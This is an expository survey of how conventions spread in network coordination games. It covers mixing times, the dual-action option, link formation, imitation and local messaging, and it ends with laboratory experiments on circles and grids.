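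Below 1/k, the barrier is no longer an obstacle, because the difference falls as the group grows. Young proved that change is then fast on every network where nobody has more than k neighbours. 1/k is also the limit beyond which a single adopter can't start a cascade on Watts's random graphs when everyone has k neighbours.

When everyone has four neighbours and q = 0.4, Γ is 6.4 on a square grid of any size but grows in proportion to the population on a random graph. The decisive feature is therefore whether groups of adopters can keep most of their links within the group, rather than the small size of neighbourhoods, to which Ellison had attributed quick change.

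In a small-world network, each player has neighbours on a d-dimensional grid and a few extra links, and the chance of an extra link to someone at distance ℓ is proportional to 1/ℓʳ. If r is less than d, many of the extra links are long, and for a small enough bias the barrier grows at least in proportion to the population, n. If r is d or more, action 1 spreads much as it does on a grid, but a few tightly linked clumps switch last. These clumps contain roughly log n players, so the barrier still grows with n, but extremely slowly.

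These contrasts do not depend entirely on logit response. Montanari and Saberi showed that, for a wider class of noisy rules, the barrier is limited on grids and grows with the population on random graphs that expand strongly enough. This class includes the rule used by Kandori, Mailath and Rob, in which all mistakes are equally likely.

### What happens during the wait

Montanari and Saberi's formula is exact only in the limit of large β. In *Convergence to Equilibrium of Logit Dynamics for Strategic Games*, Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues (2012) found an upper bound on the mixing time for every β. The mixing time is how long it takes, from any starting point, for the probability of each state to get close to its long-run value. With the normalised payoffs, it is at most exp(β × cutwidth) multiplied by a factor that grows only as a power of n and β. The cutwidth is 2 on a ring, 4 in the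 network of eight players and 2,500 in a mixed population of 100.

When one action has a clear advantage, the bound can greatly overstate the time because it ignores the bias. But it covers q = 1/2, where neither action is risk-dominant. For a ring at q = 1/2, Auletta and colleagues found a tighter bound of order exp(β) log n revisions per player, which is only twice as high for a million players as for a thousand.

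On slow networks, the long-run distribution is a poor guide to what happens within people's lifetimes. *Metastability of Logit Dynamics for Coordination Games*, by Auletta, Ferraioli and colleagues (2011), analyses the period before a population reaches that distribution. A distribution over states is metastable if a population that starts from it stays close to it for a long time. In a mixed population at q = 1/2, each convention is metastable for a time that grows faster than any power of the population size, unless noise is very high. A population that starts with a large enough majority for one action quickly gets close to that convention and stays there.

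By contrast, a population on a ring soon unites on one convention when noise is low, but which one is a matter of chance. At q = 1/2, a player on the border between two blocks has one neighbour on each action and is equally likely to choose either. The borders move at random until one action has taken over, and the expected share of players on each action stays constant. If 30 of 100 players start on action 1, the ring therefore has about a 30 per cent chance of uniting on it. If action 1 is risk-dominant, the borders tend to move in its favour. Auletta and colleagues showed that a fixed number of initial adopters is then enough to make action 1 nearly certain to take over, even on a very long ring.

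### Frequent mistakes on any network

All these barriers matter most when mistakes are rare. In *Rapid Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks*, Kreindler and Young (2012) instead kept the error rate fixed and asked how large the payoff gain must be for action 1 to spread quickly on every network.

Their players respond to the share x of neighbours on action 1, so having more neighbours does not make mistakes rarer. A player who revises chooses action 1 with probability

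f(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(b(1 − x/q))),

where b is larger when noise is lower. The initial error rate is f(0), the probability of trying action 1 when no neighbour uses it. They proved that if this rate is at least 5 per cent and the payoff gain is above 83 per cent (q below about 0.35), the expected time until half the players have adopted action 1 has the same limit on every regular network, meaning one where everyone has the same number of neighbours. The size and shape of the network make no difference to the limit.

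The argument is based on the drift, the expected change in the share of adopters per unit of time. The drift equals the average of f(x) over all players, minus the current share. On a regular network, each adopter appears in the same number of neighbourhoods, so the average of x, the share of adopters among a player's neighbours, equals the current share. The network can only change how x varies across players. With 10 per cent adoption, everyone might see one adopter among ten neighbours, or a tenth of the players might see only adopters while the rest see none.

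For any average x, the lowest possible average of f(x) lies on the curve that a string would make if stretched tight beneath the graph of f. If this curve is above the 45-degree line up to one half, adoption tends to rise on any network whenever adopters are a minority.

With an error rate of 5 per cent and a gain of 150 per cent, q = 2/7, and the string leaves the curve at about x = 0.08 and runs straight to the curve's right-hand end. At x = 0.5 the string's height is 0.5145, so the drift at 50 per cent adoption is at least 0.0145, and it is stronger when fewer players have adopted. The share of adopters cannot exceed 1, so if it rises by at least 0.0145 per unit of time on average until it reaches one half, the expected time to get there is at most 1/0.0145, or about 69 revisions per player. Kreindler and Young state the result as fewer than 80. For regular networks they reduce the bound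 to 0.42/0.0145, or about 29.

On irregular networks, their bound applies to the share of adopters weighted by number of links, which can be high even when few people have adopted. In a star, the centre has half of all the link ends, so the weighted share reaches one half as soon as the centre switches.

In their example, a new communication technology is twice as good as the old one, people review their choice once a week, and at first they choose the best response nine times out of ten. Weighted adoption of the new technology then reaches 50% in less than seven months on average, on any network.

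### Ordinary shares and changing networks

Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues (2019), in *The Speed of Innovation Diffusion in Social Networks*, removed the weighting, so their bound applies to the plain share of adopters. It also allows one-way links, links that change over time and many kinds of noise. The bound depends on r(x), the probability that a player chooses action 1 when a share x of neighbours use it. Of the straight lines that equal r(1) at x = 1 and stay on or below the curve r(x), L is the one that is highest at x = 0. The bound requires L(0) to be positive, which means that r(x) must exceed x × r(1) by at least L(0) × (1 − x) at every x below 1.

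If the line crosses the 45-degree line at p, the expected time to reach any share s below p is at most

(7.2 / L(0)) × (1 + ln(p / (p − s))).

To prove this, Arieli and colleagues replaced the players' rule with the line, which can only slow adoption down. Under the line, a player who revises in effect either tosses a coin that gives action 1 with probability p or copies a neighbour chosen at random. Every action then traces back through a chain of copying to a coin toss or to somebody's action at the start. The probability that a player's action still traces back to the start shrinks at the same rate on every network.

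A single toss may determine the actions of many players, so the share playing action 1 can be far from p. But by a theorem about sums of independent random variables, the result of the tosses is at least its average with probability at least 0.14p. If it falls short, the same argument applies to the next attempt, and the 7.2 comes from the expected number of attempts.

This generality makes the bound looser. With a 5 per cent error rate and a 150 per cent gain, L(0) is about 0.03, and the bound for reaching half the population is about 420 revisions per player, compared with 69 for the weighted share. On large regular networks, Arieli and colleagues reduce the bound to about 24.

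A network that reaches a target share of adopters may not stay there. In a large star, the leaves soon follow when the centre adopts action 1, but they also follow when it switches back by mistake. Arieli and colleagues proved that the expected time for adoption in a star to fall from everyone to below one half stays under a limit that does not depend on the star's size. By contrast, when players on a regular network follow the straight-line rule, the time for the share of adopters to fall from one level below p to a lower level grows exponentially with the population.

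### Vanishing noise and fixed noise

Two results appear to contradict each other on random graphs in which everyone has three neighbours. At q = 0.4, which is above 1/3, Montanari and Saberi's barrier grows in proportion to the population. But Kreindler and Young's method gives a limit on the waiting time for every such network, provided mistakes are common enough.

| Initial error rate | Limit on expected revisions per player |
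|---|---|
| 5% | about 22 |
| 2% | about 62 |
| below about 1.6% | no guarantee |

Both results are correct because they take limits in different orders. Montanari and Saberi let mistakes become ever rarer on a fixed network, while Kreindler and Young fix the error rate and get a bound that holds for networks of any size.

In such a network, a lone adopter's three neighbours each see one third of their neighbours on action 1. Choosing action 1 would still be a mistake, but it would lower their normalised payoff by only 0.2. If each of them makes this mistake in more than a third of revisions, a lone adopter brings in more than one other, on average, before switching back. At an initial error rate of 2 per cent, they make it 34 per cent of the time, so adoption grows from scattered mistakes. At 0.1 per cent, they make it only 24 per cent of the time. Isolated adopters then usually disappear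 without being replaced, so change is much more likely to need a large cluster of mistakes.

As noise vanishes, f(x) falls to zero for every x below q, and the string drops below the 45-degree line unless every positive share a player can see is at least q. If the largest number of neighbours is k, the smallest positive share is 1/k. Kreindler and Young's guarantee therefore holds at every noise level when q is below 1/k, the same limit that separates fast from slow random graphs in Montanari and Saberi's theorem.

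Young pointed out that a bound on the waiting time can be independent of population size and still be useless in practice if it holds only for arbitrarily small noise, because the wait then becomes arbitrarily long. But with too much noise, players choose almost at random and never stay coordinated.

Some networks are slow even with a fixed error rate. Suppose again that q is 0.4 and the initial error rate is 5 per cent, but everyone now has a great many neighbours. A player who sees 20 per cent of them on action 1 chooses it in fewer than 19 per cent of revisions, so adoption tends to fall back from that level. Arieli and colleagues proved that on regular networks the time to pass such a point grows exponentially with the number of neighbours, once that number is large compared with the logarithm of the population. A large mixed population would stay near 10 per cent adoption, whereas half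 of a three-neighbour network with the same error rate and threshold adopts action 1 within about 22 revisions per player.

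## Extra options that change which convention wins (1997–2026)

In most models that favour the risk-dominant convention, players have only two actions, cannot change neighbours, must choose the action with the highest payoff against their neighbours, and cannot discuss what to do. The payoff-dominant convention often does better when players have more freedom.

### Using both actions at a cost

People who deal with two communities often learn both languages or carry two credit cards. *Non-Exclusive Conventions and Social Coordination* (Goyal and Janssen, 1997) adds the option of adopting both conventions to the coordination game. In its example, 100 researchers along a line each deal equally with the two nearest colleagues on either side. They can subscribe to one of two electronic services, 0 or 1, or to both at an extra cost c.

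| Payoff to a researcher who subscribes to | if the colleague has 0 | if the colleague has 1 | if the colleague has both |
|---|---|---|---|
| service 0 | 10 | 4 | 10 |
| service 1 | 7 | 8 | 8 |
| both | 10 − c | 8 − c | 10 − c |

If two colleagues each have both services, they use service 0 with each other because it is better. Without the dual option, service 0 is payoff-dominant and service 1 is risk-dominant, with q = 3/7.

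Suppose researchers 1 to 10 start on service 0 and the rest on service 1. Researcher 10 has two colleagues on each service and would earn an average of 7 by using service 0, 7.5 by using service 1 and 9 − c by using both.

At a cost of 2, service 1 is researcher 10's best choice. Researcher 9 is then in the same position, and service 1 spreads along the whole line one person at a time.

At a cost of 0.4, researchers 9 to 12 all take both services if everyone revises at once. Researchers 9 and 10 then have only colleagues who can use service 0, so they drop service 1 and save the cost. Meanwhile, researchers 13 and 14 take both. The strip of dual subscribers moves along the line, and the researchers behind it use only service 0, because researchers next to dual subscribers can use service 0 without risking a mismatch.

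At a cost of 1.4, the border stops moving if researchers revise one at a time. If researcher 10 takes both services first, researcher 11 earns 7.75 from service 1 and 7.6 from both, while researcher 9 earns 8.5 from service 0 and 8.1 from both. Nobody wants to change, so the services coexist with one dual subscriber between them. In this example, such a border lasts at any cost between 1.25 and 1.5.

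Goyal and Janssen's main theorems are about a circle on which everyone has a great many neighbours, and there the middle range shrinks to a single cost. Suppose the strip of dual subscribers makes up a share w of the neighbourhood of a person at its edge. On the side of service 0, a share 1/2 − w of that person's neighbours have only service 1. Adding service 1 raises the payoff from each of them by 4, so the person is indifferent when 4(1/2 − w) = c. On the other side, adding service 0 gains 2 with each dual subscriber and 3 with each user of service 0, so the condition is 2w + 3(1/2 − w) = c. Both conditions hold only when c = 4/3. If both services start with enough people in a row, service 0 takes over at any lower cost and service 1 at any higher one. The general formula for the critical cost is

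c* = [u(0,0) − u(1,1)] × [u(1,1) − u(0,1)] / (2[u(1,0) − u(0,1)]).

In the stag hunt the formula gives 1/2, so stag prevails if hunters can prepare for both kinds of hunt for less than that. The formula depends on how much better one convention is than the other, as well as on q. Normalising payoffs as Morris does can therefore change which convention prevails when players can use both actions.

The starting numbers matter more in a mixed population. With 10 researchers on service 0 and 90 on service 1, the payoff is about 4.6 from service 0, 7.9 from service 1 and 8.2 − c from using both, where c is the cost of using both. If c is below 0.3, everyone takes both services and then drops service 1, and if it is higher, everyone moves to service 1. If 90 start on service 0 instead, service 0 wins whatever the value of c.

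### Dual users as a barrier

Letting people take both actions at once helps the better action spread if doing both costs little, but can stop it if doing both is moderately expensive. In *The role of compatibility in the diffusion of technologies through social networks*, Immorlica, Kleinberg and colleagues (2007) studied a new technology that people can use alongside an old one. They found that, in some cases, one technology survives the introduction of another only if the cost of using both lies in a narrow middle range.

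This can happen, for example, on a ring where each player has two neighbours. With normalised payoffs and q = 0.4, a match on the new technology is worth 0.6 and a match on the old one is worth 0.4. A player with one neighbour using each technology gets 0.6 by using only the new one. Using both gives the player 1 minus the cost of doing so. If that cost is above 0.4, the player switches to the new technology, which then spreads around the ring.

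If the cost is lower, the player uses both. The next player then has a dual user on one side and a user of the old technology on the other. Keeping the old technology gives this player a payoff of 0.8, and using both gives 1 minus the cost. So at any cost between 0.2 and 0.4, a single dual user stops the new technology from spreading further, and the old one survives. Below 0.2, the next player uses both as well, the first dual user can drop the old technology, and the new technology spreads again.

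The owner of the old technology would therefore want it to be partly but not fully compatible with the new one. In a talk on the work, Mahdian (2007) gave operating systems, instant messengers and document formats as examples of competing technologies with limited compatibility. Immorlica and colleagues also found that two firms may form a limited alliance against a third by making their technologies partly compatible.

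The barrier arises only when neighbourhoods are small. On Goyal and Janssen's circle, an action that is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant takes over whatever the dual option costs.

### Why one threshold no longer ranks networks

When players have only two actions, a risk-dominated action cannot spread by best responses from a finite group to an infinite network. Oyama and Takahashi (2010), in *Contagion and Uninvadability in Social Networks with Bilingual Option*, found that it can spread when players can also choose to use both actions. In their example, two players who match each get 11 on action 0 or 10 on action 1. If they mismatch, the player on action 0 gets 0 and the player on action 1 gets 3, so action 1 is risk-dominant.

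| Cost of using both | Actions that can spread from a finite group |
|---|---|
| below 5/3 | action 0 |
| between 5/3 and 40/19 (about 2.1) | either, on different networks |
| above 40/19 | action 1 |

The lower limit is Goyal and Janssen's critical cost. In the middle range, action 1 spreads along a line with suitably weighted ties, and action 0 spreads on a network in which each player on a line also has a companion. At a cost of 1.8, the following weights let action 0 spread. Each player on the line has 17.5 per cent of their dealings with each neighbour on the line, 59.5 per cent with their own companion and 5.5 per cent with the previous player's companion. Each companion has 91.5 per cent of their dealings with their own player and the rest with the next player along. Once one player and their companion use action 0, the next pair follows in three steps.

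| Who revises | What that person sees | Best choice |
|---|---|---|
| the next player on the line | 23% on action 0, 77% on action 1 | both |
| that player's companion | 91.5% on both, 8.5% on action 1 | action 0 |
| the player on the line again | 82.5% on action 0, 17.5% on action 1 | action 0 |

Almost all of the companion's dealings are with someone who now uses both actions, so the companion can drop action 1 at little risk. The companion's switch gives the player on the line enough support to drop action 1 too.

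With two actions, Morris's contagion threshold ranks all networks by how easily an action spreads on them. Adding the dual option makes such a ranking impossible, because at some costs of that option action 1 can spread on the line while action 0 spreads on the network with companions.

Networks with the same contagion threshold can behave differently. Oyama and Takahashi compared a branching tree with a ladder, which is two parallel lines joined by rungs. Everyone has three neighbours, except the person at the root of the tree, and both networks have a threshold of 1/3. Suppose a match pays 6 on action 0 and 5 on action 1. In a mismatch, the player on action 0 gets 0 and the player on action 1 gets 3. Players can also use both actions, at a cost of 1.5 per neighbour. A player with one neighbour on action 1 and two on action 0 then uses both. In the tree, action 1 spreads no further, because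 the next players out have one neighbour using both and two on action 0, so they stay on action 0. In the ladder, the two players on the next rung are neighbours. Once these two are using both actions, each has one neighbour on action 1, one using both and one on action 0, which makes action 1 the best choice. They switch to action 1, and the players on the next rung follow in the same way.

### Choosing whom to deal with

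On a fixed network, a hare hunter makes stag less attractive to their neighbours. Neighbours who can move may leave instead of switching to hare. Jeffrey Ely's 2002 model, which Weidenholzer sets out, has two islands, and each player earns the average payoff from playing everyone on their own island. Suppose everyone hunts hare on one island, until one player moves to the empty island by mistake and hunts stag. Anyone who joins that player and hunts stag expects 4 instead of 3, so the rest follow. One mistake is therefore enough to establish stag, while bringing back hare takes mistakes by a quarter of the population.

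This result depends on one island having room for everyone. Ahmed Anwar limited the share of the population that fits on one island. If the limit is above 1 − q, which is three quarters in the stag hunt, stag hunters fill one island in the long run and the people left on the other island hunt hare. If the limit is lower, people on both islands hunt hare.

People rarely leave all their partners at once, and two later models let them choose individual links. In the model of Goyal and Vega-Redondo (2005), players choose which links to form, at a cost per link, and receive the sum of the payoffs from those links. The risk-dominant convention prevails if the cost per link is below a threshold, and the payoff-dominant one if it is above.

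The stag hunt shows why in Weidenholzer's simplified version, where only the player who pays for a link earns from it. Suppose each link costs κ, with κ below 3. Hare hunters link to everyone and earn 3 − κ from each partner. Stag hunters link only to other stag hunters, because they earn nothing with hare hunters, and get 4 − κ from each partner. Stag is therefore the better choice when the share of stag hunters in a large population exceeds (3 − κ)/(4 − κ).

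| Cost of a link | Share of stag hunters needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | 3/4 |
| 1 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1/2 |
| 2.5 | 1/3 |

When a link costs 2, a link between stag hunters yields a net payoff of 2 and a hare hunter's link yields only 1, so stag hunters need half as many partners to do equally well. Above that cost, switching from hare to stag takes fewer mistakes than switching back, so stag is the only stochastically stable convention.

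Hare prevails when forming links doesn't reduce a player's payoff, whereas free movement between Ely's islands led to stag. The results differ because the model with links adds up a player's payoffs from all partners, while Ely's averages them. A hare hunter with many partners can earn more in total than a stag hunter with a few stag-hunting partners, but never more on average. Mathias Staudigl and Weidenholzer found that the payoff-dominant convention, here stag, also wins if each player can keep only a few links, because players then care more about what each partner does.

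In *On the Formation of Interaction Networks in Social Coordination Games*, Alison Watts and Matthew Jackson (2001) modelled links that both players must agree to and pay for. Low link costs again favour the risk-dominant convention, but at high costs both conventions are stochastically stable.

The reason is that their players change links and actions at separate times. Suppose everyone hunts hare and one player switches to stag by mistake. The player's links now cost money and earn nothing, so the player may cut them before returning to hare. If a second player makes the same mistake and also cuts their links, the two can link to each other and profit. Others can then join them, one mistake at a time. A move from stag to hare can build up in the same way, because stag hunters cut their links to anyone who hunts hare. Neither move requires a large share of the population to make mistakes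 at once. In Goyal and Vega-Redondo's model, a player changes action and links together, so nobody follows until enough others have switched, after which everyone switches.

Watts and Jackson also found cases in which a convention that is neither payoff-dominant nor risk-dominant remains stochastically stable, because a few isolated players who switch to it can start a new network around it.

### Copying successful players

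Players need to know the game's payoffs to choose a best response. People may find it easier to see who is doing well and copy them. Suppose players on a ring interact with one neighbour on each side, and copy the action of whoever earned most among the people they can see.

If three adjacent players hunt stag and everyone else hunts hare, the stag hunter in the middle earns 8, the two at the ends earn 4, and every hare hunter earns 6. The hare hunters next to the group can see the players at its ends but not the one in the middle, so they keep hunting hare. If they could see two places in each direction, they would see the middle player earning 8 and switch to stag. The group would grow to five, then seven, and eventually include everyone.

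Carlos Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer proved a general version of this in 2008. If players can see beyond the people they deal with, for instance to their neighbours' neighbours, the payoff-dominant convention is the only stochastically stable one on any network with more non-overlapping neighbourhoods than there are players in the smallest neighbourhood. One neighbourhood of stag hunters is enough to start stag spreading, because someone in it earns the highest possible payoff. Eliminating stag takes at least one mistake in each of the non-overlapping neighbourhoods. On the two-neighbour ring, three mistakes can start the move to stag, while moving back takes mistakes by about a third of the population.

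If players see only the people they deal with, the risk-dominant convention prevails when each player has one neighbour on each side. With three on each side, the two players in the middle of a group of six stag hunters earn 20 each while hare hunters earn 18, and the nearest hare hunters can see that these two earn more. Wider neighbourhoods therefore help the payoff-dominant action here, whereas they helped the risk-dominant one under best responses on Blume's grid.

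Imitation can also favour stag without a network. In a 1996 model by Arthur Robson and Fernando Vega-Redondo, players meet in random pairs. Two stag hunters who happen to meet earn more than anyone else, and the rest copy them.

When the hare hunter on the ring joins the group of three stag hunters, the hunter's payoff falls from 6 to 4 and recovers only when the next player joins too. Players who know the game and care about their next payoff would refuse to join, so these results hold only if people imitate, judging an action by how well it does for somebody else.

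### More than two actions

When people choose between two actions, a mixed population and a ring select the same convention and differ only in how quickly they reach it. They may select different conventions when there are three actions, as in this game from Young's 1993 article.

| Payoff to a player who chooses | against X | against Y | against Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Y | 5 | 7 | 5 |
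| Z | 0 | 5 | 8 |

Z is risk-dominant against either of the other actions alone, and everyone is best off when all use it. But a mixed population spends nearly all its time at Y when mistakes are rare. If just over 3/8 of the players on Z switch to X by mistake, Y becomes the best response for everyone, because it does fairly well against both X and Z. Leaving Y takes slightly more mistakes, by 2/5 of the players.

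On a ring where each player has two neighbours, Z prevails. A player with one neighbour using Y and the other using Z gets 12 by choosing Y and 13 by choosing Z, so Z can spread from a single player through a population using Y. If one player in a population using Z chooses X by mistake, the two neighbours may switch to Y, but Z then spreads back from both sides.

Alós-Ferrer and Weidenholzer showed that an action that wins every pairwise comparison always prevails on this ring if there are three actions, but may fail if there are more. With any number of actions, an action prevails on the ring and in a mixed population if it is the only best response whenever at least half of a player's neighbours use it. Opolot adapted this stronger condition to other networks by replacing one half with the network's contagion threshold. He also covered actions that replace one another in a chain, each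 spreading through a population that uses the one before.

Even an action that nobody would choose deliberately can affect which convention prevails. Suppose hunting stag earns a very high payoff against anyone who chooses a third, always inferior action. If everyone interacts with everyone, a few people who choose that action by mistake can make stag the best choice for the whole population, and so change the prevailing convention. Weidenholzer showed that this does not happen on a large enough ring, because such a mistake influences only the people nearby and hare soon spreads back.

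### Messages that travel only a short distance

When neither action is better, people can settle on one by talking, as when they choose which day of the week to rest. Hutchcroft, Rospuskova and Tamuz (2026), in *Local Coordination and the Geometry of Social Networks*, asked how well people can match their neighbours if messages reach only those within r steps. Each player sends private messages once, and then all players choose simultaneously.

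Hutchcroft and colleagues consider strategies that treat the two actions alike, so each player is equally likely to end up with either. This excludes always choosing action 1, which would match everyone perfectly but would assume they had already agreed on it. Without messages, players can only toss coins, and half of neighbouring pairs mismatch. The paper measures inefficiency as twice the share of mismatched pairs, so it is 1 here.

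On a long line, players can do much better by dividing into blocks of 2r + 1, where r is the number of steps a message can travel. The player in the middle of each block leads it by tossing a coin and telling the others which action to use. Mismatches occur only where two blocks meet, and only half the time, so the average inefficiency is 1/(2r + 1). When r is ten, about 2.4 per cent of neighbouring pairs mismatch. Nobody gains by disobeying, because even a player at the end of a block knows what one neighbour will do and can only guess about the other, who follows a different leader.

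No method does better than leaders on a long ring. Two players 2r + 1 steps apart receive no messages from a common source, so they mismatch half the time. Whenever they do, at least one neighbouring pair between them must mismatch. The mismatch probabilities of the 2r + 1 neighbouring pairs must therefore add up to at least 1/2, and leaders achieve this minimum. On a square grid, leaders of square blocks with r + 1 players on each side reduce the inefficiency to 1/(r + 1).

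The same method works on any network that divides into groups with few links between them, provided each group has a member within r steps of all the others. If a share ε of all links runs between groups, the inefficiency with leaders is at most ε. Mathematicians call networks that divide in this way amenable or hyperfinite. These networks include all those that can be drawn without crossing links, as long as there is a limit on how many neighbours anyone has.

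Large random graphs do not divide like this. Where everyone has three neighbours and short loops are rare, a connected group of m players has about m + 2 links to outsiders. If the players are divided into small groups, at least about a third of all links run between groups, so leaders would leave at least about a sixth of neighbouring pairs mismatched. Expander graphs, in which every group of up to half the population has many outside links for its size, have the same problem.

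Hutchcroft and colleagues proved that even a cleverer use of messages could not bring mismatches close to zero, even if players followed instructions against their own interests. Their argument shows how any method that did so could be used to divide the network.

Each player's action depends only on the random choices of people within r steps. The proof measures how much each of those people influences it. If their choices are revealed one at a time, in random order, a person's influence is the average share of the uncertainty about the action that disappears when that person's choice is revealed. If a player always obeys a leader, the leader has all the influence. If a player follows the majority of three coin tosses by different people, each of the three has a third of the influence. This measure is an application of the Shapley value, which game theorists use to divide the gains from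 cooperation.

The influences on any player add up to 1, so they can serve as probabilities for assigning that player a leader. Two neighbours who nearly always choose the same action must be influenced nearly equally by each person. The proof draws one random number for each potential leader and uses these numbers for every player. It assigns each player the leader whose number is smallest relative to their influence on that player, so neighbours with similar influences usually get the same leader.

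Players with the same leader form a group, and everyone in it is within r steps of that leader. If a share p of neighbouring pairs mismatch, at most a share 4√p of the links run between groups. A method with very few mismatches therefore exists only if the network can be divided into such groups with few links between them. On the random graph where each player has three neighbours, 4√p must be at least about 1/3, so at least 0.7 per cent of pairs mismatch. Using leaders leaves a sixth of pairs mismatched, far above this limit, and whether leaders are always the best method is still unknown.

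These limits hold when the network is large compared with r. In a random graph of a million people with three neighbours each, a typical pair is about twenty steps apart, so a single leader can reach everyone with messages that travel slightly further. On a grid of a million people, messages with a range of twenty steps still require thousands of leaders, but fewer than 3 per cent of neighbouring pairs end up mismatched.

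If everyone within range can hear a leader, a player near a border may prefer to follow the leader of the next group. Hutchcroft and colleagues solve this by removing any player with more neighbours outside the group than inside, and repeating until there is nobody left to remove. The remaining groups are 1/2-cohesive, so their members have no reason to defect. Counting links, as Morris's proofs do, shows that the process can remove only a limited number of players. The bound on inefficiency rises from ε to at most ε times the largest number of neighbours any player has.

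The players also need to know the groups and the leaders in advance, which takes some coordination. On networks that look the same from every position, they can instead use random public messages to form groups and pick leaders. The inefficiency is then at most ε(1 + log(1/ε)), though messages must travel four times as far.

The impossibility result also covers players who send no messages but keep reacting to their neighbours. If they start with independent coin tosses and treat the two actions alike, each player's action after t rounds depends only on players within t steps. On a large enough random graph, no such rule can make neighbours match almost perfectly within a fixed number of rounds.

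## Experiments with people and with language-model agents (1998–2026)

Which convention prevails depends on how people respond to their neighbours, and since the late 1990s economists have measured these responses in laboratories. They usually seat students at computers, give each a few anonymous neighbours and have everyone play the same game for 20 to 80 rounds. In the first experiments below, action 1 is the safe, risk-dominant action, like hunting hare, and action 0 is the payoff-dominant one.

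### Closed groups, circles and a grid

In *Coordination and local interaction*, Keser, Ehrhart and Berninghaus (1998) compared groups of three with circles of eight. Every player interacted with two neighbours, who were the rest of the group in the first case and the players on either side in the second. The groups of three quickly coordinated on action 0, while the circles eventually coordinated on action 1. This seemed to fit Ellison's prediction that the risk-dominant convention soon takes over a ring.

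Berninghaus, Ehrhart and Keser (2000), in *Conventions and Local Interaction Structures*, compared these results with those from four new games. Two players who match on action 0 get 90 each, and two who match on action 1 get 80. In a mismatch, the player on action 1 gets 60 and the player on action 0 gets 10, so the threshold of action 1 is 30/(30 + 70) = 0.3. Each population played 20 rounds, and after each round players saw how many of their neighbours had chosen each action. Players on a circle or grid knew how many neighbours they had, but not the shape or size of the network. The stakes were small, since a player earned 18 German marks if everyone always chose action 0 and 16 if everyone always chose action 1.

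In the 1998 experiment, players received only the lower of the payoffs from their two neighbours. In the new games, they received the average, which gives the same best responses as adding the payoffs. Eight populations played each game.

| Network | Payoff | Action 1 in first round | Action 1 in all rounds | Populations that reached all-1 | Populations that reached all-0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
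| Closed group of 3 | lowest | 29% | 15% | 2 | 7 |
| Circle of 8 | lowest | 47% | 75% | 8 | 1 |
| Closed group of 3 | average | 25% | 12% | 1 | 8 |
| Circle of 8 | average | 31% | 28% | 2 | 5 |
| Circle of 16, four neighbours | average | 47% | 34% | 1 | 4 |
| Grid of 16, four neighbours | average | 51% | 61% | 5 | 1 |

With the lowest payoff, all eight circles reached all-1 at some point. According to the paper's introduction, all eight also ended there, but according to its detailed results, only four did. With the average payoff, players in circles no longer clearly favoured action 1, and the difference between circles and closed groups was not statistically significant.

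Five of the eight circles in the experiment reached all-0, and four of them stayed there until the end. This would almost never have happened if players had strictly followed best responses. On a circle, where each player has two neighbours, one neighbour on action 1 is enough to make action 1 the best response. Under that rule, if anyone starts on action 1, somebody will be using it in every later round, so a circle can reach all-0 only if all eight players choose action 0 in the first round. With 31 per cent choosing action 1 at first, the chance of that is about 5 per cent for each circle.

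People's choices at the border between the two actions explain this result. When the game paid the average payoff, players on action 0 with one neighbour on each action switched to action 1 in 20 per cent of cases. Players on action 1 in the same position switched to action 0 in 18 per cent of cases. The border was therefore about as likely to move one way as the other, as it is on a ring where neither action is risk-dominant. When the game paid the lowest payoff, the rates were 35 per cent for switching to action 1 and 13 per cent for switching to action 0, so action 1 tended to advance.

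Action 1 is the best response in both games for a player at the border, who has one neighbour on each action. Choosing action 0 instead loses that player 20 points when the payoff is the average and 50 when it is the lowest. Berninghaus and colleagues cite a similar result from an experiment by Battalio, Samuelson and Van Huyck, in which the risk-dominant equilibrium was more likely to emerge when players had more to gain from a best response.

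Some players may also have kept choosing action 0 in the hope that their neighbours would switch to it. On the average-payoff circle, players with one neighbour on each action chose action 1 in 40 per cent of cases during the first ten rounds and in 60 per cent during the last ten. This suggests they became more myopic as the end approached. An earlier study by Berninghaus and Ehrhart found that the payoff-dominant equilibrium became more likely when groups had more rounds to play. Twenty rounds are too few to show whether the circles that settled on all-0 would eventually have left it, as models of rare mistakes predict.

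Players on the circle and grid of sixteen received identical instructions, so comparing the two tests the effect of the network's shape. When each player has four neighbours, Morris's contagion threshold is 1/2 on a circle and 1/4 on a grid. At q = 0.3, action 1 can therefore spread from a small group on the circle but not on the grid. In the experiment, people chose action 1 much more often on the grid than on the circle. But about half of them started with action 1, so the experiment did not test how it spreads from a small group. The grid also has split equilibria, but no population reached one.

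Berninghaus and colleagues attribute the difference to how often players changed their choices. Players switched in 14 per cent of decisions on the grid and 11 per cent on the circle, and those who had seen more switching among their neighbours were more likely to choose the safe action. In simulations that applied the same response rule to both networks, players switched 50 per cent of the time on the grid and 27 per cent on the circle.

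Simulated players on the grid changed their choice 50 per cent of the time because their successive choices were independent. If the grid is coloured like a chessboard, each player's neighbours are all on the opposite colour. The players all revised at once and ignored their own previous choice, so a player's choice in one round depended only on the first-round choices on one colour, and the next choice depended only on those on the other. On the circle, many of a player's neighbours are also neighbours of each other, so successive choices were more alike.

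### How people err

The games with four neighbours show how closely people followed the best response. Action 1 pays more when at least two neighbours use it.

| Neighbours on action 1 | Payoff from action 1 | Payoff from action 0 | Chose action 1 on the circle | Chose action 1 on the grid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 90 | 2% | 5% |
| 1 | 65 | 70 | 9% | 21% |
| 2 | 70 | 50 | 53% | 58% |
| 3 | 75 | 30 | 88% | 80% |
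| 4 | 80 | 10 | 97% | 98% |

Mistakes in a given direction were rarer when they lost the player more points, as logit response assumes, but their frequency also depended on the direction. When one neighbour was on action 1, choosing it lost a player only 5 points, and players on the circle did so 9 per cent of the time. When two neighbours were on each action, choosing action 0 lost a player 20 points, yet they did so 47 per cent of the time.

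Players' responses were nearly symmetric around one half. On the circle, players with one neighbour on the other action switched to it in 9 per cent of cases when it was action 1 and 12 per cent when it was action 0. They behaved roughly as if q were 1/2 instead of 0.3, which removes most of the risk-dominant action's advantage and makes first-round choices more important. Peski's theorem requires that switching to action 0 is never easier than the mirrored switch to action 1, and on this circle the two switches were about equally easy.

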